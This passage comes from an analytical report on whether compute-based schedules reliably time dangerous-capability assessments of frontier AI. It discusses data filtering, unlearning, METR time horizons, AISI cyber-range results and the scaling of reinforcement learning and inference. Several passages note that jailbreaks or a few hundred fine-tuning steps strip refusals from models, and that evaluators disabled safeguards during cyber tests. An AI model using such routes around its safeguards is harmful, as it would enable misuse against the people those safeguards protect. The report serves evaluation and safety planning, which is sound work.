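Models trained at the same scale can also differ in hazardous knowledge if a developer removes the text that teaches it from the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8.4% of the main training set. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same number of training tokens, so they used the same compute.

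The unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP biology. The filtered models scored much lower on tests of this knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training could withstand. A schedule based on compute would treat the filtered and unfiltered models as equally dangerous.

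Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models across two orders of magnitude of compute and found that filtering became more effective with scale. Their largest filtered models did about as well in medicine as unfiltered models trained with 7,000 times less compute, a gap of more than six fourfold increases in compute.

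Filtering makes a compute schedule overcautious as long as the filter stays in place, but a change in the data can make the schedule test too late. If a developer filters one model and not its successor, or adds a large collection of specialist biology text, knowledge of that subject could rise as much as it normally would over several testing intervals while general effective compute rises less than fourfold. No fixed correction to the compute count would solve this, because the effect of filtering depends on scale. A developer would need to treat a change in the data as a reason to test again.

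The evidence on filtering comes from small models and mostly from stand-in subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a related method removed Spanish or Wikipedia's biology articles from models that were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so the researchers judged it by loss alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not stop their models from using dangerous text placed in the prompt, for instance by a search tool, so a test without such tools would understate what the models could help with.

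Other methods suppress knowledge without removing it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) changes a 7-billion-parameter model's internal signals as it runs, without changing its weights. This cut the model's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. Someone with a copy of the weights could leave the intervention out, so the lower score applies only to the protected system. WMDP also tests only what a model knows about cyberattacks, while carrying one out takes a long series of actions.

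Refusals similarly hide ability, by an amount that compute does not predict. Ren and colleagues tried three kinds of jailbreak, which are inputs designed to make a model drop its refusals. The share of attacks that failed correlated with compute at between −0.09 and −0.23, so models trained with more compute were no better at resisting them. A developer that tests a model with its refusals intact could record a low hazard score that a determined user would easily exceed. Fine-tuning exposes the underlying ability more reliably than jailbreaks, since it usually removes existing protections on open models within a few hundred steps. Hazard scores can be compared with compute only if testers remove these protections in the same way from every model they compare.

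## Do cyber and autonomous abilities rise in step with compute?

Premise 3 is hardest to check for agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as breaking into a network. Researchers have tracked agents' progress closely since 2025, but almost always by date rather than by compute.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and found that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Agents often seemed to have the skill for each step but to struggle to string many steps together, which is consistent with success rates multiplying across steps.

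Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, set out the procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's suite contains 228 software tasks, each with a program that scores the result. Engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. Models then attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve for each model:

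ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes, regardless of how long the model takes. The constant a measures how able the model is, and b measures how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right-hand side is zero, and the 80% horizon is the t at which it equals ln 4.

Suppose b is 0.69, so that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a four-hour horizon would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks.

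The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relation from METR's data on 26 models. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for models than two-minute tasks, but that the relation was close to the assumed one elsewhere. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

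The newest models are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous leader, released two and a half months earlier, had an estimate of about five hours, just below the bottom of that interval.

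### Months and compute

Time horizons have grown exponentially with release date, and from 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) refitted METR's results for models since late 2024 and estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new doubling time is 3.6 months and that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about a working week. Both figures come from The Information, a news outlet.

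None of these figures shows that horizons follow compute. METR's fit does not use release dates, and over the same years developers used more compute, found better methods and trained models more heavily on software tasks. Steady progress in any of these could produce a straight line when horizons are plotted against time. A compute schedule depends on how much horizons lengthen when effective compute rises fourfold.

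Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to establish it in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Becker works at METR. They treat the horizon as a function of effective compute. If the horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, that function has to be a power law:

horizon ∝ (effective compute)^γ

They then assume that better methods come from experiments and that compute limits the number of experiments. It follows that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of a developer's total research compute, so halving the compute growth rate would halve the horizon's. The assumption fails if researchers' labour is the main limit, or if AI systems start to do much of the research themselves.

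The power law also predicts that, among models that share a training recipe, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, regardless of release date. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, with less care than METR normally takes, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, although the trend flattened for the largest models.

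Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had too little data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the compute a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss, the single slope explained 95%. They estimated γ at about 0.45.

With that exponent, a fourfold rise in effective compute multiplies the horizon by 1.9, and a sixfold rise multiplies it by 2.3. The model in the example above would go from completing a third of eight-hour tasks to nearly half. That is a modest change for one assessment interval, and if the estimate held for the largest models, compute would be a good basis for scheduling autonomy assessments. A sixfold buffer would be wide enough whenever the dangerous tasks were at least 2.3 times as long as those in the warning test.

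There are good reasons to doubt that this trend holds. The data cover only two model families, Llama and Qwen, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive. A curve that bends downwards fitted slightly better than a straight line, which would mean that each further fourfold rise in compute adds less to the length of tasks models can complete. The Llama and Qwen models are also of roughly the same generation as GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes. Horizons in that range grow with little real gain in ability, so the slope may be different for models that work for hours.

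The pace since 2024 doesn't fit the estimate either. The table shows how fast effective compute would have to grow to produce each doubling time if γ were 0.45.

| Period | Doubling time of the horizon | Implied growth in effective compute per year | Time for a fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 14× | 6.4 months |
| Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 78× | 3.8 months |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 160× | 3.3 months |

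The first row is believable. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that better methods multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year, so the first row requires training compute to grow fourfold a year. At the same rate of improvement in methods, 78-fold growth would require training compute to grow 22-fold a year. Amodei put the growth of available computation in 2023 at eightfold. Either methods have been improving much faster, or each multiple of effective compute now lengthens tasks by more than it did for Llama and Qwen.

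Whitfill and colleagues' estimate for methods cannot show whether horizons and effective compute rise together. They converted the growth in horizons to effective compute and subtracted training compute, so the estimate includes every gain they could not otherwise explain. Its 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Effective compute measured this way keeps pace with horizons by definition, so using it as evidence that the two rise together would be circular.

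### What outsiders can't see

The Llama and Qwen test was possible because outsiders could run every size of both families and knew or could estimate the compute behind each. They can't do either for the leading commercial models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute as early as 2023. To draw a compute curve for OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues started with its tax filings and outside estimates of its spending, then guessed which chips it used, at what price, and how fully it used them. This gave them a rough total for research and training combined, but no figure for any single model.

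An outsider who sees one model do far better than the last therefore doesn't know whether the newer model had twice or fifty times the effective compute. A twofold increase would be alarming, because the jump in ability would have happened within a single interval of a fourfold schedule. If the increase was fiftyfold, the schedule would have required two more assessments between the two models.

Evaluators with privileged access can tell the public only part of what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. The assessment covered how much AI is speeding up research, but the same reason would apply to compute figures and gains from better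 methods.

External measurements of a model's horizon are also a poor basis for estimating its compute. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12 in task length. With γ at 0.45, this corresponds to a factor of about 260 in effective compute, or four assessment intervals.

### Tasks with a checkable result

METR's suite consists mostly of tasks that a program can score, and models do worse on other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update included exercises that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff rated none of them useful.

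Developers' own records show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete the company's real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success roughly tripled in those seven months, not far from the pace of METR's trend. But the level is much lower, since an agent that completes fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks is far from handling tasks that take a working week. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

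Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such records that influential forecasts greatly overstate what models can do in practice. He notes that at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Agents can improve at different speeds on long tasks they used to fail and on short tasks they must complete almost every time, so the answer depends on the success rate chosen.

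His argument is less reassuring about hazardous abilities than about office work. An attacker can usually tell whether an intrusion has succeeded and can try again after a failure, so a success rate well below 80% may be enough. Cyberattack tasks are also easy to check, which puts them among the kinds of work where models have improved fastest.

### AISI's cyber trend

AISI measures cyber ability much as METR measures software ability. Its narrow cyber suite contains self-contained tasks that require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a test system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon and gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

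In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

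The February estimate was fairly robust for the models it covered, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. It was also close to the 4.2 months that AISI found in METR's software results, so cyber ability and general software ability rose at similar speeds. This gives premise 3 some support, but only in calendar time. Each point in AISI's trend is the most capable model at the time, and the developer, recipe and compute may all have changed between points.

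How far the two newer models exceeded the trend is uncertain because the suite's tasks were not hard enough. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. When a model almost never fails, a fitted curve cannot establish the task length at which it would begin to fail. AISI gave both models error bars that extend very far upwards, and it could not calculate horizons without the token limit because success rates were too high.

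### The 32-step attack and the token budget

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" is a small, undefended company network that takes 32 steps to attack once the attacker has initial access. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

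AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved that range before. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to compare the two models precisely, because six successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, and three successes with a rate of about 7% to 65%.

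The newer checkpoint is a problem for a schedule based on compute. It had stronger cyber results than the earlier one, and AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release. Anthropic has not said how much training separated the two versions, but two checkpoints of one model are unlikely to differ fourfold in pretraining compute.

The number of tokens a model may use on an attempt also affects the result. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, 40 times the limit in its narrow suite, and plotted the average number of completed steps against tokens used. It found that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens and that recent models gain the most from a higher limit. A low limit therefore makes the gap between two generations look smaller. Using a fixed limit makes AISI's trend comparable over time, but the trend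 then understates what a well-funded attacker could get from the newest model.

### Zero Energy

The December 2026 results are the most abrupt so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger security controls than earlier ones, and AISI did not plant a route through it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the time and cost.

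| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that AISI had expected the range "to remain a challenge for much longer".

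The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But the test may understate the models' abilities in other respects. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security notes that larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

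Both Astra models solved the range every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed about a third of the time and 40% of the money that the other did. Cost per success therefore kept improving after the success rate had reached 100%. It bears directly on danger, because more people can afford to repeat a cheaper attack. But it can't be calculated until a model first succeeds, so it could not have been used as an advance warning.

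### A true jump, a pass mark or faster inputs

The apparent jump on Zero Energy could be due only to AISI's pass-or-fail scoring. The time-horizon curve gives a rough check. In the earlier example, where doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, a model's time horizon must grow 27-fold to raise its chance on a task from one in ten to three in four. At one doubling every four months, this takes 19 months. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out within a few months of each other, so under this curve, steady growth in time horizon does not explain a change from no successes to 11 out of 11.

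But the curve describes an average over many tasks, and the success rate on a single task can rise much more steeply. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, each task has its own difficulty, scattered around the value predicted by the time humans take to complete it. Averaging many steep curves with different midpoints gives a shallow one. They also allow for repeated runs of one AI model on one task to succeed or fail together, as they would if the AI model either understood the problem or did not. The success rate on a single range can then go from 0% to 100% while the average over a large suite moves by its usual amount.

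This explanation fits the facts but can't be confirmed from them. On "The Last Ones", AISI can count completed steps and see whether a failing model was getting closer. Zero Energy has no planned route and therefore no agreed list of steps, so it is hard to tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's total failure how close it came.

Part of the case for a true jump is how the models worked. AISI reported that the Astra models carried out original and experimental security research on their own, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. This new way of working could plausibly open up many tasks at once. But earlier ranges had routes that a model could simply find, so models had less need to do such research there, and a harder test may have revealed an ability that had been growing unobserved. In the spring, two companies' models exceeded AISI's trend at about the same time, which makes it more likely that the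 whole industry was gaining from a common source and less likely that the cause was a lucky training run.

Faster growth in inputs would make abilities rise faster over calendar time even if the relation between effective compute and ability had not changed. More training compute, larger token budgets and better methods would all shorten the doubling time, and reinforcement learning favours tasks whose results a program can check. AI may also have begun to speed up its own development, which would have the same effect. Newsroom America reports that METR's redacted study put the possible acceleration at Anthropic at a factor of two.

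When to run assessments depends on which of these is right. If inputs are growing faster, a compute trigger is better than a calendar one because it automatically shortens the time between tests, as long as the developer's measure of effective compute counts the inputs that are growing. If each multiple of compute now yields more ability than before, a compute trigger will prompt tests as often as it used to, but models will change more between them. And if ability on individual hazardous tasks rises much more steeply than the average, developers can't tell from the trend in horizons how close a model is to managing a particular task.

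A developer could separate these explanations by running models of several sizes, all trained with the same recipe, on a cyber suite, as Whitfill and colleagues did with software tasks, and plotting success rates against effective compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have the models and compute figures to do it. If OpenAI had used Zero Energy as a warning test, it would have seen no warning from GPT-5.6 Sol and complete success from GPT-6 Astra. Without OpenAI's compute figures, outsiders can't tell whether a fourfold schedule would have placed another test between the two models.

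## Does the argument survive reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and inference compute?

Premise 4 is that developers can count gains from post-training, better tools and inference compute in the same unit as gains from pretraining. Pretraining loss can't be that unit. In the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training raises the probability of the attempts that succeeded. Because this doesn't train the model to predict ordinary text, its loss on held-out text may not fall even as it gets much better at mathematics or at breaking into computers. Inference compute doesn't change the loss at all, because a model has the same weights whether it answers at once or reasons for an hour.

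Counting FLOP doesn't solve the problem either. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. Quadrupling that reinforcement learning would have raised total training compute by only 11%.

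### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was much better, but OpenAI probably used less compute to train it, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Every earlier GPT model had used more compute than the one before it.

Epoch AI traces the reversal to post-training. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Around September of that year, reasoning techniques made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining one. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train performs as well overall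 as one that cost $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and data, and it was under competitive pressure to release something soon.

These figures are rough because Epoch AI estimated both models' compute from outside OpenAI, and it warns that the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. The comparison also covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Even the final run is hard to define, because it is unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute of a large model that wrote its training data.

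GPT-4.5 does not show that pretraining had stopped working. In the personal newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimated how benchmark scores vary with pretraining compute, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored on or above that trend. Pretraining compute predicted GPT-4.5's performance reasonably well but not GPT-5's, because most of GPT-5's advantage did not come from pretraining compute.

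The failure affected more than one model. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. A developer that had tested GPT-4 and then counted only raw FLOP would not have reached its next fourfold trigger with any of those models, although they included reasoning models such as o3. Epoch AI expected the pattern to end once post-training took up a large part of the total compute budget, and so expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. If that is right, raw compute will become more informative again, but only as long as no other input that improves models with little compute takes post-training's place.

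### Faster progress since 2024

The shift also appears in the overall pace of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. A line that bends once, in April 2024, fits these scores better than a straight line. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before the bend and 15 points a year after it.

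There is good evidence of a speed-up, but its size and date are uncertain. Only 17 models set a new best score in those four years. When Epoch AI refitted the line to resampled data, in 90% of the results the speed-up was between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold and the bend was between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which would mean progress had been accelerating all along.

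Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after that date range ended. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same objection about time horizons. It dates the faster trend to February or March 2024 and points out that several models without built-in reasoning lie on it.

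Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight kinds of curve predict later data on four measures of ability. On three of them, two separate straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster. If progress did jump in this way, a single unbroken line would tend to bend upward before the jump, which could explain the early date.

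According to Epoch AI, nobody can assign the gain to one cause because heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and long written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check. The fourth, an index of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, but it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The faster trend is therefore more likely to apply to cyberattacks, whose results are also easy to check, than to an average over all tasks.

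### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Premise 4 would be easier to defend if the newer inputs followed scaling laws as regular as the one for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues looked for such a law in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They trained models on mathematics problems and tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts that reach the right answer, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted this formula:

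R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. The formula applies to one pretrained model and one set of training problems.

In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the noisy first 1,500, and the rest of the run followed it closely. The fitted ceiling was a pass rate of 0.645. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the same stretch, gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to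 45,000. Three repeat runs at a smaller scale gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

This forecast succeeded, but it was easier than it looks. In the fit to the largest run, C_mid is about 10,900 GPU-hours and B is 1.70. On that fit, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000 hours. The forecast therefore had to predict a rise of at most three percentage points over a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of 10,000 in compute.

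With the same constants, a fourfold rise in pretraining compute removes 19% of the reducible loss by the Chinchilla formula, wherever the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the effect depends on the starting point. A fourfold rise from half of C_mid takes the model from 24% to 76% of its total gain, while one from twice C_mid takes it from 76% to 97%. A developer on the steep part of the curve could gain most of the available improvement within one assessment interval, and the extra compute might barely change the FLOP total.

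The ceiling changes with the training recipe. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers during training also raised it, and the larger mixture-of-experts model reached 0.71, overtaking the small model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some recipes never settled into a curve, including one modelled on DeepSeek's that became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. A fit from one recipe is therefore little help in predicting the results of the next, and a developer that improves its recipe between two models needs new runs to find the new ceiling.

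In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide reinforcement learning compute among the number of problems, attempts per problem and training steps. Their 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters also produced S-shaped curves. But the results depended on how the pretrained model and the mix of problems interacted, as well as on total compute. Gains ran out earlier on hard problems, which the model solved in at most one of 16 attempts, than on easy ones, which it already solved in 30% to 60% of attempts. Training settings that helped on the easy set made runs on the hard set unstable.

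The hard set is the better guide to hazardous tasks, because a developer cares most about the ones its models still fail. Reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success to learn from. If a model never succeeds, there is no early part of the curve to fit. OpenAI's coding forecasts had a similar limit, since they needed every model to solve each problem at least once.

Both groups measured progress on problems similar to those the models had trained on. That is enough to compare training methods, but scheduling safety assessments also requires knowing how training on mathematics affects abilities that were not trained. Khatri and colleagues found that the validation pass rate generally correlated with scores on other benchmarks, but when they used small batches of problems, those scores stagnated early while the pass rate kept rising. They left tasks with many steps, including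 agentic ones, to future work, although the most dangerous abilities depend on such tasks.

### What more inference buys

For inference compute, the regularity that researchers report most often is that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

accuracy ≈ a + b log(C_inf)

C_inf is the compute spent on answering, and a and b depend on the model and the task. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derive this relation by modelling reasoning as a partly random search through a network of skills. Their theory explains a pattern that others had already observed, which is weaker support than correctly predicting the results of a later run. They note that an earlier proposal to add inference to the pretraining power law was not fitted to data. AISI's curves of completed attack steps against tokens are closer to a measurement, but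 they describe a few models on a few simulated networks.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish longer reasoning within one attempt from many separate attempts. If each separate attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and the user can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Each row of the table has four times as many attempts as the row above.

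| Attempts | 1% chance per attempt | 0.1% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 400 | 98% | 33% |
| 1,600 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The curve is predictable once p is known, but a small error in p changes it a lot. A test with 25 attempts would probably record no successes for the model in the second column of percentages, yet someone able to pay for 1,600 attempts would have an 80% chance of at least one success with the same model. The formula also assumes that the user can recognise a success, but someone following a laboratory protocol may not learn for weeks whether a batch has failed.

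The effect of longer reasoning within one attempt is harder to forecast. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite results in which step-by-step reasoning let models do tasks on which larger models had shown no improvement. A developer who extended the flat trend across model sizes would have forecast continued failure.

Inference compute is hard to fit into any schedule tied to training because the user chooses it after training has ended. A developer can address much of this by testing the model with as large an inference budget as a realistic attacker could afford. But the same budget buys more inference each year. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the unit price of inference fell by 90% in 18 months. At that rate, an attacker with a fixed sum could buy four times as much inference from the same model after about 11 months.

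### Cheap enhancements as multiples of compute

The idea of expressing all these gains in one unit predates reasoning models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it tools or better prompts. It expresses each technique's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to reach the same score without the technique. If a model trained with compute C and given a calculator matches a plain model trained with 5C, the gain is 5.

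Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning they needed typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a search engine, a calculator and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, and fine-tuning added only about 0.1% to Toolformer's training compute. Another technique used a second model to choose the best of 100 answers to a mathematics problem. This improved performance as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would, but took about 200 times as much compute per answer.

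Two fourfold intervals make a sixteenfold increase, so one technique that takes little compute and gives a twentyfold gain could carry a model past two scheduled assessments. Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer for this reason.

Their figures also show the limits of the unit. Toolformer's tools gave it a gain of more than 20 on factual questions and no significant gain on translation, so the model's compute equivalent depended on the task. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers and could often give only a lower bound, because the enhanced small model had beaten the largest plain model available. They did not know how gains combine or how they change with scale, though some techniques work only in large models. The unit is also undefined for tasks that the plain model can't do at all. In one of their cases, a GPT-4 agent planned and ran chemical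 syntheses through laboratory equipment, and no multiple of training compute gives a meaningful comparison.

### Anthropic's change of yardstick

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic replaced loss with automated tests in "risk-relevant domains". It defined a K-fold rise in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that the baseline model would gain from K times the training compute. This definition is close to Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain.

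The change improves the trigger and makes it depend less on the predictability argument, because the developer now measures rises in capability. Under the 2023 version, a developer inferred from loss that a model was more capable and trusted that danger had risen by a similar amount. Under version 2.2, it runs cheap tests on coding or science and starts a full assessment when the scores have risen enough. The fourfold multiple of compute only sets that threshold, and a scaling law still converts scores into compute. Anthropic could have written "ten points on this benchmark" instead, although a multiple of compute puts different tests on one scale and helps engineers plan when a pretraining run will need its next assessment.

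Measurement still requires premise 3, because automated coding tests are useful as a trigger only if cyber ability doesn't change sharply when coding scores move a little. Anthropic's new measure also left out post-training gains, which stayed on the six-month schedule, because its definition refers to the performance of a pretrained model.

Six months may be a long time for post-training. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, though it thought such growth could last little more than a year. At that rate, compute would rise about thirtyfold in six months. On the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their largest run, a thirtyfold rise centred on C_mid, the curve's midpoint, takes a model from 5% to 95% of the total gain that reinforcement learning can produce on those problems. Anthropic's policy did allow its Responsible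 Scaling Officer to order an assessment earlier.

The full assessment had the same gap. Its test was whether a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", which excludes the kind of gain that premise 4 has to bound. Anthropic did require testers to fine-tune the model, test it without its safety training and leave a margin for techniques that might appear in the following months, but it called the effects of those future techniques very difficult to estimate.

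Developers have continued to move towards measuring scores directly. According to Globaia's summary of METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the benchmark trend in the assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index includes gains from reinforcement learning because it scores the finished model.

### Did effective compute always include these gains?

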